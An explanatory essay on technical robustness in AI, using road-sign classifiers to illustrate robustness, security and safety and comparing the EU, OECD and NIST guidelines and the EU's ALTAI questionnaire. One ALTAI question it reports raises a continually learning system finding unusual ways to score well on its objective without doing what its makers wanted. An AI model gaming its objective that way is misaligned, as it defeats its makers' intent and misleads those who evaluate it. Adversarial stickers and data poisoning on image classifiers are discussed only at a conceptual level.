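# Technical robustness in trustworthy AI guidelines and in developers' work

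## What it means for an AI system to be robust

Robustness, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. A machine-learning model learns from a sample of past data, but people may use it under conditions the sample doesn't cover, so a model that did very well in testing can perform badly in use. Robustness also appears in guidelines for trustworthy AI, in which governments, expert groups and companies set out what they expect of AI systems. These guidelines usually use the term "technical robustness", which covers more than engineers mean by "robustness".

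Engineers do not agree on what "robustness" means. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) summarised around 370 papers and found the notion "ill-defined", with each branch of machine learning approaching it differently. Much of the confusion comes from people using a few related terms as if they meant the same thing.

### Six properties of a road-sign classifier

A car might use a classifier to read road signs from its camera. Developers train the classifier on photographs that people have labelled ("stop", "speed limit 50") until it can name the sign in a photograph that was not in the training set. On the road, it must also handle fog, signs with stickers on them, and signs from countries where the developers collected no pictures.

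A traffic sign classifier's *accuracy* is the share of signs it names correctly in a given test. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories, and a standard image-recognition network called ResNet50 correctly classified 92.6% of their test images. That figure applies only to those test images. *Reliability* means that the classifier works consistently over time under the conditions its developers had in mind. A classifier that reads a clear stop sign on Monday but misses it on Tuesday because of an intermittent software fault is unreliable, even if its test score is high.

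*Robustness* concerns how well a system works when conditions change, such as when fog rolls in. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, distinguish it from *resilience*, the capacity to recover from a failure such as a hardware fault or a software bug. A sign reader that crashes and restarts within a second is resilient, but it may still be useless in fog.

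*Security* concerns people who want the system to fail. The sticker is one way to attack it, but an attacker can also alter the training data and leave the road signs alone, so a team that tests only with altered signs has examined just part of its security problem. In one experiment in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), small changes to the training images cut a classifier's accuracy on German signs from 99.90% to 10.6%. The attack was fragile, since accuracy stayed above 90% when as little as a twentieth of the training images were left unaltered.

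*Safety* is about harm, and accuracy is a poor guide to harm because it counts every mistake equally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) includes a danger grade of 0, 1 or 2 for each possible mix-up between signs. Reading a 20 limit as a 30 gets a 1, while reading it as a 50 gets a 2. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore differ considerably in how dangerous they are. Safety also depends on the rest of the car, especially its fallback plan, which is what the system or its driver does once the sign reader has failed.

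### Fog, foreign signs and stickers

Engineers call a specified change to a system's input or environment a *perturbation*. A tester can measure the effect of a natural perturbation such as fog by showing a model the same scene twice, once clear and once foggy, so that only the fog differs. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) does this with models that answer questions about videos. Fog lowered the average accuracy of 23 openly available models from 72.3% to 63.6%, with losses ranging from 5.0 to 12.6 percentage points depending on the model. These are general video models, not sign readers, but the same test design applies to sign readers.

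A sign detector can also perform worse on signs from another country, even when nobody has altered the images. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, trained a sign detector on data from 14 European countries. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for finding signs and locating them exactly, was 0.55 on that European dataset and 0.38 on data from more than 60 countries. Both datasets came from the same sensor configuration, so the team attributed the drop to the data. Further training on the wider dataset raised the detector's score on that dataset to 0.65.

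How well a model performs in another country also depends on the country. Zhao and colleagues also retrained their models without any images from the region under test, and ResNet50 then scored 95% on Belgian signs and 85% on Slovenian ones. Perturbation and distribution shift can overlap too. For a classifier trained only on summer photographs, a foggy November is both a perturbation of each image and a distribution shift.

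The sticker is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make the model err. Tocchetti and colleagues give the usual formal definition, an input that lies close to a valid one by some measure of distance but produces a different output. The alteration can be as crude as a plain black or white sticker. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes an attack that places such stickers at the same spot on every sign, after a search for the spot that works best. Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the model's weak points, so a tester who tries a few stickers at random will probably underestimate the danger.

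### A relation with four parts

It is natural to speak of robustness as something a system simply has, the way one might call a coffee machine robust. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this leaves out most of what matters. On their account robustness is a relation, and a claim about it has four parts:

- the *target*, which must stay stable;
- the *modifier*, which changes;
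- the *domain*, the range of changes that count;
- the *tolerance*, the amount by which the target may move.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with T for the target under normal conditions, Tₘ for the target once the modifier has been set to m, D for the domain, d for a measure of distance and α for the tolerance:

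d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

The word "every" makes this a strict standard. If the classifier's performance collapses at a single fog density, the claim of robustness is false, even if such fog occurs only once in ten years. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which weight each scenario by its likelihood. They also insist that the relation is causal, meaning that it concerns what *would* happen to the target if someone changed the modifier. A team can therefore investigate it by simulating fog instead of waiting for real fog.

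The claim "this sign reader is robust" cannot be checked unless all four parts are specified, and the experiments on road signs show how much can depend on each one.

Whether a system counts as robust depends on the target of the attack, since a sign classifier can be vulnerable to stickers even if a car that uses one is not. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that make signs undetectable. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against academic models. On the cars, the attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, although against certain functions an attack worked every time. The attacks seem to fail partly because many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, store it until the car has passed,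 so a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the system might detect it.

Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small sign classifier by several methods and tested each version in snow and rain at five levels of severity. In the heaviest rain, the version trained only on clean images scored 57.9%, while a version trained to withstand adversarial changes to pixels scored 54.0%.

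That second version also shows why the domain has to be explicit. It got 96.6% of the signs right at the second level of snow but less than 70% at the fifth, so anyone who calls it robust to snow must say how much snow. The domain also has to specify combinations of conditions. The simulated drives in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) include an altered stop sign in perfect weather, one under severe sun glare, and one in dense fog with a low sun. Testing fog and altered signs separately would not show how a system copes with both together. A team also can't avoid choosing a domain by requiring robustness to everything. Freiesleben and Grote point out that universal domains make little sense, because every model's performance drops under some conditions.

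The right tolerance depends on how serious a mistake would be. They compare a model that supports clinical decisions, where the tolerance should be low, with one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Losses that would be unacceptable in a sign reader that controls a car's speed can be acceptable in one that helps to update a map, with a person checking the results.

A complete claim might be that in daylight fog with visibility down to 100 metres, on German roads, the share of stop and speed-limit signs that the car reports correctly falls by no more than three percentage points. These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to choose every one of them. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about European law in *Lost in Vagueness*. They start from the intuitive definition, that small changes in input should cause small changes in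 output, and ask which changes, which output and how stable. They find that answering these questions leads to a definition that fits only one case. They condense the questions into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a single concept rather than a loose label for unrelated problems, because the same four-part structure fits fog, stickers and the other cases researchers discuss. They also argue that it is more than *generalisation*, which in its standard sense means doing well on new data from the same source as the training data. A model needs to generalise before it can be robust, but generalising doesn't show how it will perform when the source changes. Their case is persuasive as an account of the concept, which gives teams a common form for their claims but leaves the content to them.

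### Measuring the drop

The basic measure of robustness is a subtraction:

performance drop = performance on normal data − performance on changed data

A team compares the drop with a *threshold*, the largest loss it will accept. For the video models in fog, the drop is 72.3 − 63.6 = 8.7 points, which is acceptable under a threshold of ten points but not under a threshold of five. The measurement doesn't determine which threshold is right.

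Models with the same accuracy can differ in how far it drops on harder images. On the full test set of Zhao and colleagues, ConvNeXt and BLIP2 both scored 94.3%. On small, unclear signs, with images below 30 by 30 pixels, ConvNeXt fell to 90.9% and BLIP2 to 89.3%, so a maximum allowed drop of four points would admit ConvNeXt and exclude BLIP2. This comparison is looser than the one with fog because the small signs are a subset of the test images, not degraded copies of them, and some of the drop may come from which kinds of sign happen to be small.

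The measure has two weaknesses. First, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy in fog, because its accuracy is already at chance. *GRAPE-Bench* notes more mildly that low accuracy on clean videos may leave less room for a drop. A limit on the drop therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy. Second, an average over all fog densities can look acceptable even when performance at one density is disastrous, which the strict definition rules out.

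Accuracy also does not measure whether the model's confidence falls along with its performance. In the heaviest rain, the clean-trained classifier of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had a calibration error above 30%, meaning that its stated confidence and actual accuracy were on average more than 30 percentage points apart. A fallback plan that hands control to the driver whenever confidence is low would be hard to rely on with such a classifier. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* more broadly criticises judging robustness by task metrics such as accuracy, because the practice lacks a theoretical justification. Still, the drop in performance is easy to compute and explain, and most of the results above are some kind of drop.

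### From a value to a measurable property

Ethics guidelines are far more abstract than a measured drop in performance, and four terms help to distinguish the levels of abstraction. A *value* is something people care about, such as not getting hurt on the road. A *principle* turns the value into a general rule of conduct, such as "prevent harm". A *requirement* is something a system must have for its makers to follow the principle. A *measurable property* is something a test can confirm or refute, such as a performance drop of at most three points in a stated range of fog.

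Bayram and Ahmed describe the European Union's guidelines as having three levels: three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical and robust), four principles and seven requirements. One requirement is "technical robustness and safety", which the guidelines connect to the principle of preventing harm. Bayram and Ahmed add that the guidelines do not discuss at length how to implement it. Turning the requirement into a testable property means choosing a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance, probably many times for a single product.

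Guidelines also use the word more broadly than engineers do. Under guidelines, a technically robust system is secure, safe when it fails, accurate, reliable and reproducible (it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions). Engineers use "robustness" for one part of this, stable performance under change. A sign reader that loses only one point of accuracy in fog may be robust in the narrow sense and still fall short of the broad requirement, because outsiders can tamper with its training data or because nobody has decided what the car should do when mud covers the camera.

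## How the EU, OECD and NIST guidelines define technical robustness

The European Union's broad notion of technical robustness came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a 52-member body that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) explains that the group had to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are 38 mostly wealthy countries, published guidance on many of the same topics in 2019, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in 2023. None of the three texts is binding, and they divide the subject quite differently.

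### From two components to three in the EU text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, gave trustworthy AI two components. The first was "ethical purpose", meaning that people develop and use AI in ways that respect fundamental rights, the law, and core principles and values. The second was technical robustness, because even with good intentions "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". For example, a system meant to warn drivers about speed limits could still injure someone if it were poorly engineered.

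The draft's opening chapter set out the rights, principles and values that make up ethical purpose. The next listed ten requirements that the group derived from these, including robustness, and the last turned the requirements into assessment questions. The draft therefore treated technical robustness both as a component alongside ethics and as a requirement that followed from ethics. This matters for the dispute over whether robustness is a value.

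At this stage, robustness and safety were still separate requirements in a list of ten, which the group put in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. Robustness meant that algorithms are secure, reliable and able to cope with errors and inconsistencies from design through to use. Safety meant that the system does what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment.

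The draft received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented its final text on 8 April 2019. Under the final text, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Compliance with the law, which the draft had included in ethical purpose, became a separate component. The robust component expanded to cover a system's social environment as well as its engineering.

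The group also cut the ten requirements to seven, mostly by pairing them. It combined robustness and safety into "technical robustness and safety", and paired non-discrimination with design for all, privacy with data governance, and human oversight with human autonomy. It kept transparency and accountability under separate headings and gave societal and environmental well-being its own heading.

Since April 2019, people discussing the guidelines have used "robust" in three senses, some broader than others. It can mean one of the three components of trustworthy AI, one of the seven requirements, or what engineers mean by it, which is performance that stays stable under change. A developer who reads that AI "must be robust" has to work out which sense the writer intends.

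### The four parts of the EU requirement

PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guide from a European research project on data protection, quotes the expert group's 2019 definition in full. The definition describes technical robustness as "closely linked to the principle of prevention of harm". Under it, developers should take a preventive approach to risk so that systems reliably behave as intended, "minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". This should remain true if the operating environment changes or if other agents, human or artificial, interact with the system in an adversarial way. Developers should also protect people's physical and mental integrity.

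In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had called the principle "do no harm" and read it broadly. Harm could be physical, psychological, financial or social, and avoiding it could include avoiding damage to the environment. The principle is relevant to robustness because harm doesn't require bad intent. If a car misses a stop sign in fog and hits a pedestrian, the injury is the same whether or not anyone intended it. A principle that judged only people's intentions would therefore leave out much of the harm AI systems can do.

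Under the definition, developers are to *minimise* unintended harm but *prevent* unacceptable harm. Someone therefore has to decide which possible harms the team will reduce as far as it can and which it will not allow at all, but the definition includes no rule for deciding this.

The group listed four parts under the definition. The draft already contained all four in some form, and it describes most of them at greater length than the Commission's summary of the final text does.

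*Resilience to attack and security* is needed because AI systems, like all software, have vulnerabilities. An attacker can change the data or the system's behaviour so that the system makes different decisions or shuts down. The draft adds that unexpected situations can also corrupt data, and that poor governance can give unauthorised people access to the algorithms. The heading therefore covers both accidents and attacks, though a team would test for them in different ways. For attacks, the group suggested adversarial tests and "bounty hunting", in which outsiders earn a reward for finding flaws.

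*Fallback plan and general safety* covers what a system does after something has gone wrong. The system might switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or wait for a human operator before continuing. For example, a car that can no longer read signs could use the speed limit stored in its map or hand control to the driver. Elsewhere in the draft, the group recommended a mechanism for shutting down safely and resuming operation afterwards. It also held that, other things being equal, a system with more autonomy needs more extensive testing and stricter governance.

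*Accuracy* is the ability to classify information correctly, or to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. The draft mentions an AI system's confidence in the same sentence but does not specify how closely confidence should match correctness. It also sets no minimum score.

*Reliability and reproducibility* means that independent evaluators can confirm and reproduce the system's results. The group acknowledged that this is hard because many AI systems are complex, opaque and partly random, and small differences in training can change the outcome. It also warned that poor reproducibility could lead to unintended discrimination. A team that has kept no record of its data and settings can't expect an outsider to repeat its test.

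None of the four parts is specifically about robustness in the narrow sense, meaning how well a system performs when conditions change, as they do in fog. The overall definition does cover changes in the operating environment, and under reproducibility the draft calls for consistent results across different situations and input data. But a team that worked through the four headings one by one could test for attacks, write a fallback plan, measure accuracy on ordinary data and document everything without measuring how much performance drops under changed conditions.

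The group left out numbers because it thought AI needs a tailored approach, since a system that recommends songs does not raise the same concerns as one that recommends critical medical treatment. That is a fair reason for not setting a single threshold, but it leaves each team to set its own. PANELFIT's guide ties the four parts to duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This gives them some legal backing, though mostly only where a system processes personal data.

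### OECD principle 1.4

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the EU guidelines. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and it drew on an expert group of more than 50 people that had met four times. The recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 update, reports 47 adherents, including the European Union.

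The OECD recommendation has five principles, and principle 1.4 is "Robustness, security and safety". Its main clause calls for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe from design to retirement. They should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

This comes close to the four-part form that Freiesleben and Grote give for a robustness claim. The target is appropriate functioning, the modifier is the way people use the system and the conditions around it, the domain runs from normal use to adverse conditions, and the tolerance is any risk that is not unreasonable. All four parts are present, but none is definite enough to test. "Other adverse conditions" has no outer limit, and two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether missing one sign in every thousand is an unreasonable risk.

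OECD principle 1.4 also covers foreseeable misuse, which is a useful addition. If a driver falls asleep because the car usually reads the signs correctly, its makers could have predicted that misuse, so under the principle they can't dismiss the case as the driver's fault.

Governments have revised the recommendation twice. In November 2023 they changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, and to reflect that some systems keep changing after deployment. In May 2024 they revised the principles. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, counts three new provisions in the 2024 update, along with others that the OECD amended or moved.

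The 2019 version of the OECD's principle 1.4 included risk management and traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct which data and decisions lay behind an output. In 2024 the OECD expanded both and moved them to principle 1.5, on accountability. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This is the closest the OECD text comes to the EU's fallback plan, but it relies on people to intervene, whereas the EU's version also allows the system to switch procedures by itself.

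The OECD also added a clause on mechanisms to strengthen information integrity while respecting freedom of expression. Few engineers would consider this part of robustness. A text generator that produces convincing false news in every language and under every condition is robust in the narrow sense, but that robustness makes it more harmful.

What a guideline includes under robustness depends partly on how it is edited. The summary line on the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a page on its AI website, still includes the continual assessment and management of risks. The provision on risk management is now under accountability, however, so a developer who read only principle 1.4 would miss that provision.

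### NIST's division into several characteristics

NIST, a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, covers the contents of the EU's technical robustness requirement under three separate characteristics of trustworthy AI: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". These are among the seven characteristics listed in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

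NIST lists robustness under "valid and reliable", alongside accuracy. It takes its definition from an international technical specification, which describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Engineers use the word in this sense. NIST also treats "generalizability" as a synonym for robustness, although Freiesleben and Grote distinguish the two.

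NIST then makes the idea much more demanding by including uses that nobody anticipated at first and saying that the system should perform "exactly as it does under expected uses". Taken literally, this allows no change in performance under any conditions. No video model in the fog experiment described earlier would pass, since even the most stable one lost five percentage points. NIST calls robustness a goal, which is probably the right way to read the sentence, but it can't serve as a test if no system reaches it. NIST also says that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people, which is more practical because a system can meet this requirement by stopping.

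Under NIST's definition, a "safe" system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. "Secure and resilient" covers adversarial examples, tampering with training data and the theft of models. It also covers withstanding unexpected events and, where necessary, the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully", which is again close to a fallback plan.

| Matter | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD principle 1.4 (2024 text) | NIST framework (2023) |
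|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | In the overall definition, but not one of the four parts | Foreseeable use or misuse and other adverse conditions | "Robustness", under valid and reliable |
| Attacks | Resilience to attack and security | "Secure", without further detail | Secure and resilient |
| Failure | Fallback plan and general safety | People can override, repair or decommission the system | Safe; graceful degradation, under secure and resilient |
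| Accuracy | A part of its own | Not named | Under valid and reliable |
| Reliability | Paired with reproducibility | Not named | Under valid and reliable |
| Reproducibility | Paired with reliability | Not named | Not named |
| Limit on harm | Minimise unintended harm, prevent unacceptable harm | No unreasonable safety or security risks | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |

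The three texts mostly cover the same subjects. All of them deal with changed conditions, attacks and failure, and include some limit on harm. But the EU group uses "robustness" to name the whole requirement, the OECD uses it as one of three words in a heading, and NIST treats it as part of validity. A supplier who assures a customer that a system "meets the robustness requirement" could therefore be promising very different amounts of work, depending on the text.

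The guidelines also differ in how openly they discuss trade-offs. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The EU guidelines place both under one requirement, so a team can face a trade-off within it. NIST also states that human judgement should determine the metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". It adds that analysis can reveal a trade-off but not how to resolve it, which depends on the values at stake in the context.

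As of early December 2026, the EU text of April 2019 is still current, and the OECD has not revised its recommendation since May 2024. The OECD's next report on the recommendation is due by May 2029. NIST is revising its framework, according to a notice on its chapter. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. It standardises terms for resistance to attack, which is one part of technical robustness, but does not change the general definition.

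### How the lists became fixed

The EU guidelines base technical robustness on a principle that two ethicists first proposed for medicine. A project called AI4People collected nine principles from a European advisory group on ethics and 36 from other sources, such as the Montreal Declaration and a committee of the UK House of Lords. It sorted them under the ethicists' four principles: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It then added a fifth, explicability, which combines being understandable with being accountable. The High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five in its draft of the EU guidelines, citing the "benefits of convergence".

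In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. In July 2020, the EU group turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment list, and the EU AI Act later made robustness a legal duty. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it moved provisions between headings and lengthened some headings, but kept five. This is understandable, since every government or company that has organised its policy around the headings would have to redo that work if they changed.

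In its draft, the expert group described the ten requirements as non-exhaustive and the guidelines as a living document. It also warned that a code of ethics for one domain "can never function as a substitute for ethical reasoning itself".

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one independently of an international body. The researchers coded the contents and identified eleven overarching principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

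Robustness is neither one of the eleven principles nor one of the codes from which the researchers built them. The closest codes are under non-maleficence, the ethicists' term for not doing harm, and include safety, security, protection, precaution and prevention. The researchers mention reliability in their discussion of trust, as one suggested way to build it.

The figure of 60 is therefore not a count of guidelines that require robustness. A document could be included for opposing bodily harm in general terms, without addressing how a system behaves when its inputs change. Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents interpreted harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. The first two can occur without any malfunction, as when a lending model discriminates consistently.

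Their count supports the conclusion that preventing harm was a widely shared principle by 2019. Technical robustness was one way of making that principle more specific, and the EU group made it a heading, but many others did not. The researchers stress that guidelines that agreed on the words still differed substantially on what the principles mean, why they matter, to whom they apply and how to put them into practice.

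### Whether robustness is a value

There is a good argument that robustness is a different sort of thing from privacy and fairness, even though the guidelines list them together. Many people think privacy is worth having for its own sake, whereas stable performance is worth having only if the performance itself is. For example, the EU group's draft lists identifying people without their consent among its critical concerns. If developers made a camera system that identifies passers-by in this way robust to poor light, scarves and patterned clothing meant to confuse it, the engineering would be better, but people in the street would lose their remaining ways of avoiding the system. NIST makes a similar point when it calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable.

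On this view robustness has *instrumental* value, meaning that it is good as a way of achieving something else. A footnote in the draft distinguishes this from being good in itself. Jobin and colleagues report a similar argument about transparency, which some regard as a "proethical" condition that can enable or impair ethical principles but is not one itself. This description fits robustness fairly well, since robustness can also impair other principles as well as enable them.

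The opposing view, that robustness is more than a technical matter, focuses on the developer instead of the system. A developer who releases a road-sign reader without checking how it performs in fog risks other people's safety, and has done something wrong even if the winter is clear and nobody gets hurt. The wrong lies in the failure to take care, though the product's purpose may be excellent. If preventing unintended harm is an ethical duty, as the principle of prevention of harm implies, then developers owe robustness testing to the people their systems affect, and calling it merely technical makes neglect too easy to excuse.

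A defender of the instrumental view can accept nearly all of this and reply that the duty is to prevent harm, and that robustness is only one way to do so. The team could restrict its sign reader to clear weather and have the car hand over to the driver in good time when fog appears. The team would then have met its duty, even though the classifier would be as fragile in fog as before. This reply seems right about robustness in the narrow sense of stable performance. Stable performance is often the best means of preventing harm, though it sometimes causes harm.

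This argument works less well against the broad EU requirement, which already includes the fallback plan. A team that restricts its sign reader and plans the handover is following that requirement rather than getting around it. The broad requirement is better understood as a duty of care with some technical properties attached, and a duty of care is itself an ethical matter. Much of the disagreement comes from using "technical robustness" for both the property and the duty.

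Even the duty has a gap, because it concerns unintended harm. A system can meet the definition's demand that it "reliably behave as intended" whatever its owners intend, and the camera system above does behave as its owners intend. One could read "preventing unacceptable harm" broadly enough to forbid such a system, but it is more natural to leave that to the requirements on privacy, human agency and fairness. A team therefore has to decide whether a system should exist at all before counting robustness in its favour, and robustness test results can't help with that decision.

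### Hagendorff's objection to technical fixes

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) gives a more suspicious explanation of why such requirements appear on the lists. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 major guidelines Hagendorff compared. Hagendorff found it striking that the most frequent topics were those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Examples include robustness and safety, which people tend to implement as technical solutions because they are easy to express mathematically.

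Hagendorff argues that guidelines treat AI systems as isolated objects that experts can optimise, and so overlook the social and ecological relationships around them. Almost none of the guidelines discussed AI in connection with care, welfare or ecological networks. Only two mentioned protecting whistleblowers, and only one mentioned the hidden labour and resources AI depends on, such as the work of labelling data and the energy that computers consume. Hagendorff relates this to the psychologist Carol Gilligan's contrast between an ethics of justice, based on calculation and rules, and an ethics of care, and notes that men wrote most of the guidelines. Companies can also use voluntary guidelines to suggest to lawmakers that binding rules are unnecessary.

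If this is right, technical robustness is on the list partly because engineers already knew how to work on it, so its inclusion is weak evidence of its moral importance.

Hagendorff's own table gives reason to doubt that topics get into guidelines because technical fixes are available. Safety and cybersecurity, which share a row, appear in 15 of the 21 guidelines. The row for the common good, sustainability and well-being, for which nobody has a technical fix, appears in just as many. Explainability appears in only 10, although it is the subject of a large technical research field. The table can't show how often guidelines included robustness, because robustness has no row of its own.

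The ethical targets may also have come before the technical tools. Hagendorff writes that researchers make enormous technical efforts to meet ethical targets in accountability, fairness and privacy, as one would expect if the targets came first. The history of the EU list also suggests this order, since the principle behind technical robustness came from medical ethics, where "do no harm" had no formula attached. Robustness is also harder to operationalise than it looks, because choosing the conditions and the acceptable drop in performance is harder than measuring the drop.

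The objection is more convincing as a prediction of what happens next than as an explanation of why harm prevention is on the lists. A team that faces a broad requirement and a deadline will probably begin with existing software, such as a benchmark of noisy images or a library of standard attacks, and may stop there. The fallback plan needs conversations with the drivers or nurses who will take over when the system fails, which no library provides. Hagendorff found that only two of the 21 guidelines contained any genuinely technical explanation, and those were sparse, so in most cases a team that wanted more than the headings had to look elsewhere.

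## The EU assessment list: turning the requirement into questions

In the last chapter of the EU guidelines of April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI rewrote its seven requirements as a pilot assessment list, a set of questions for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. The European Commission ran a trial of the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could answer online questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people, or send in examples of good practice through a forum called the AI Alliance. Selected companies also gave fifty in-depth interviews. According to the Commission, more than 350 stakeholders took part.

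The group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. On the ALTAI website, the group says that after the trial it shortened the list, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and cut back on ambiguous adjectives.

ALTAI also changed the description of technical robustness. The 2019 definition called for preventing "unacceptable" harm, whereas ALTAI calls for preventing unintended harm "where possible". A team that follows the newer wording has to judge how much prevention is possible instead of deciding which harms it will not allow at all, and a team with a deadline may judge this leniently.

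### Who fills it in and what they get back

The group recommends that a mixed team complete ALTAI, because no single person is likely to know all the answers. *How to complete ALTAI* suggests including designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, the front-end staff who will work with the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and managers. The team should assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before starting, and look for outside advice if it gets stuck on a question.

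In the online version, some questions only establish what kind of system is being assessed, while the answers to others determine which recommendations the team receives. The team also rates its own compliance with each requirement. At the end, it gets the recommendations and a diagram of its self-assessed performance on the seven requirements, both of which are confidential. No outsider checks the answers, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements.

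### The robustness questions

The chapter on technical robustness and safety has 21 main questions, some with sub-questions, in four groups. The groups match the four parts of the requirement in the guidelines, except that fallback plans now come under reliability instead of general safety.

The group's questions on attack and security cover the damage the system could do if it broke down or if someone attacked or misused it. They also cover certification, exposure to attacks, protective measures, attack tests and the duration of security updates. The group names three kinds of attack. *Data poisoning* corrupts the training data, and *model evasion* uses adversarial examples. *Model inversion* is defined in the question as inferring the model's parameters, but in the glossary as inferring information about the training data. A hospital team that read only the question might protect its model's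 parameters but not the patient records used to train it.

Under general safety, a team should have defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use of the system. It should have identified threats, including design faults and threats from the environment, and graded how critical their consequences are. The group also asks whether there is a duplicate or parallel system in case the main one fails, and whether the team has a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new review.

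The questions on accuracy concern the possible damage from errors, the quality of the data, monitoring, and what users are told to expect. They also cover whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. For example, if doctors treat every patient whom a model flags as likely to deteriorate, later records will no longer show what happens to such patients without treatment. In a footnote, the group warns that accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives as well.

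The last group covers reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility. A team should have tested fallback plans for errors "of whatever origin", procedures for triggering those plans, and a way to handle low-confidence results. If the system keeps learning during use, the team should have considered whether it might find unusual ways to score well on its objective without doing what its makers wanted.

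The list still has no separate question about robustness in the narrow sense. The glossary includes it under reliability, where a system counts as reliable only if it also works properly on "novel inputs", meaning ones that were absent from both its training and its earlier tests. Many engineers would call that robustness, and someone who skipped the glossary could answer the reliability questions with tests on familiar data.

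A team can answer nearly all of the questions with yes or no. Only one requires a number, the period for which users will get security updates. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, criticises ALTAI for its yes-or-no questions and for not providing more detailed suggestions with them.

### What a full answer contains

A useful answer needs evidence that others can inspect, a named person who is responsible, and a threshold at which the answer changes from yes to no. In the robustness chapter, the group often asks for documentation but never asks who is responsible or what the threshold is. Answering yes can take a lot of work, as in the following examples, which apply three of the group's questions to the road-sign reader. The thresholds in these examples are invented.

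One question on the list is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" Both terms refer to authorised attacks by people acting as an enemy, and a team could truthfully answer yes after spending an afternoon putting a few stickers on signs. Evidence would be a report of which attacks the testers tried, on which version of the model, and how often each succeeded. It should also record whether they attacked the classifier alone or the whole car, since attacks that worked on academic models mostly failed on commercial vehicles. The owner could be a security engineer with the authority to delay a release. The threshold could be that no attack in an agreed set hides a stop sign from the car on more than one in 200 approaches.

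The group also asks whether the data represent the environment in which the system will operate. The evidence is a comparison of the countries, seasons and sign types in the data with those the car will encounter where it is sold, with a separate test result for each. An average would not be enough, because a detector trained on 14 European countries did much worse on a wider set. The owner has to be someone who is told when the sales department adds a country. The threshold would be a minimum score for every country, and the car would not read signs automatically in a country below it.

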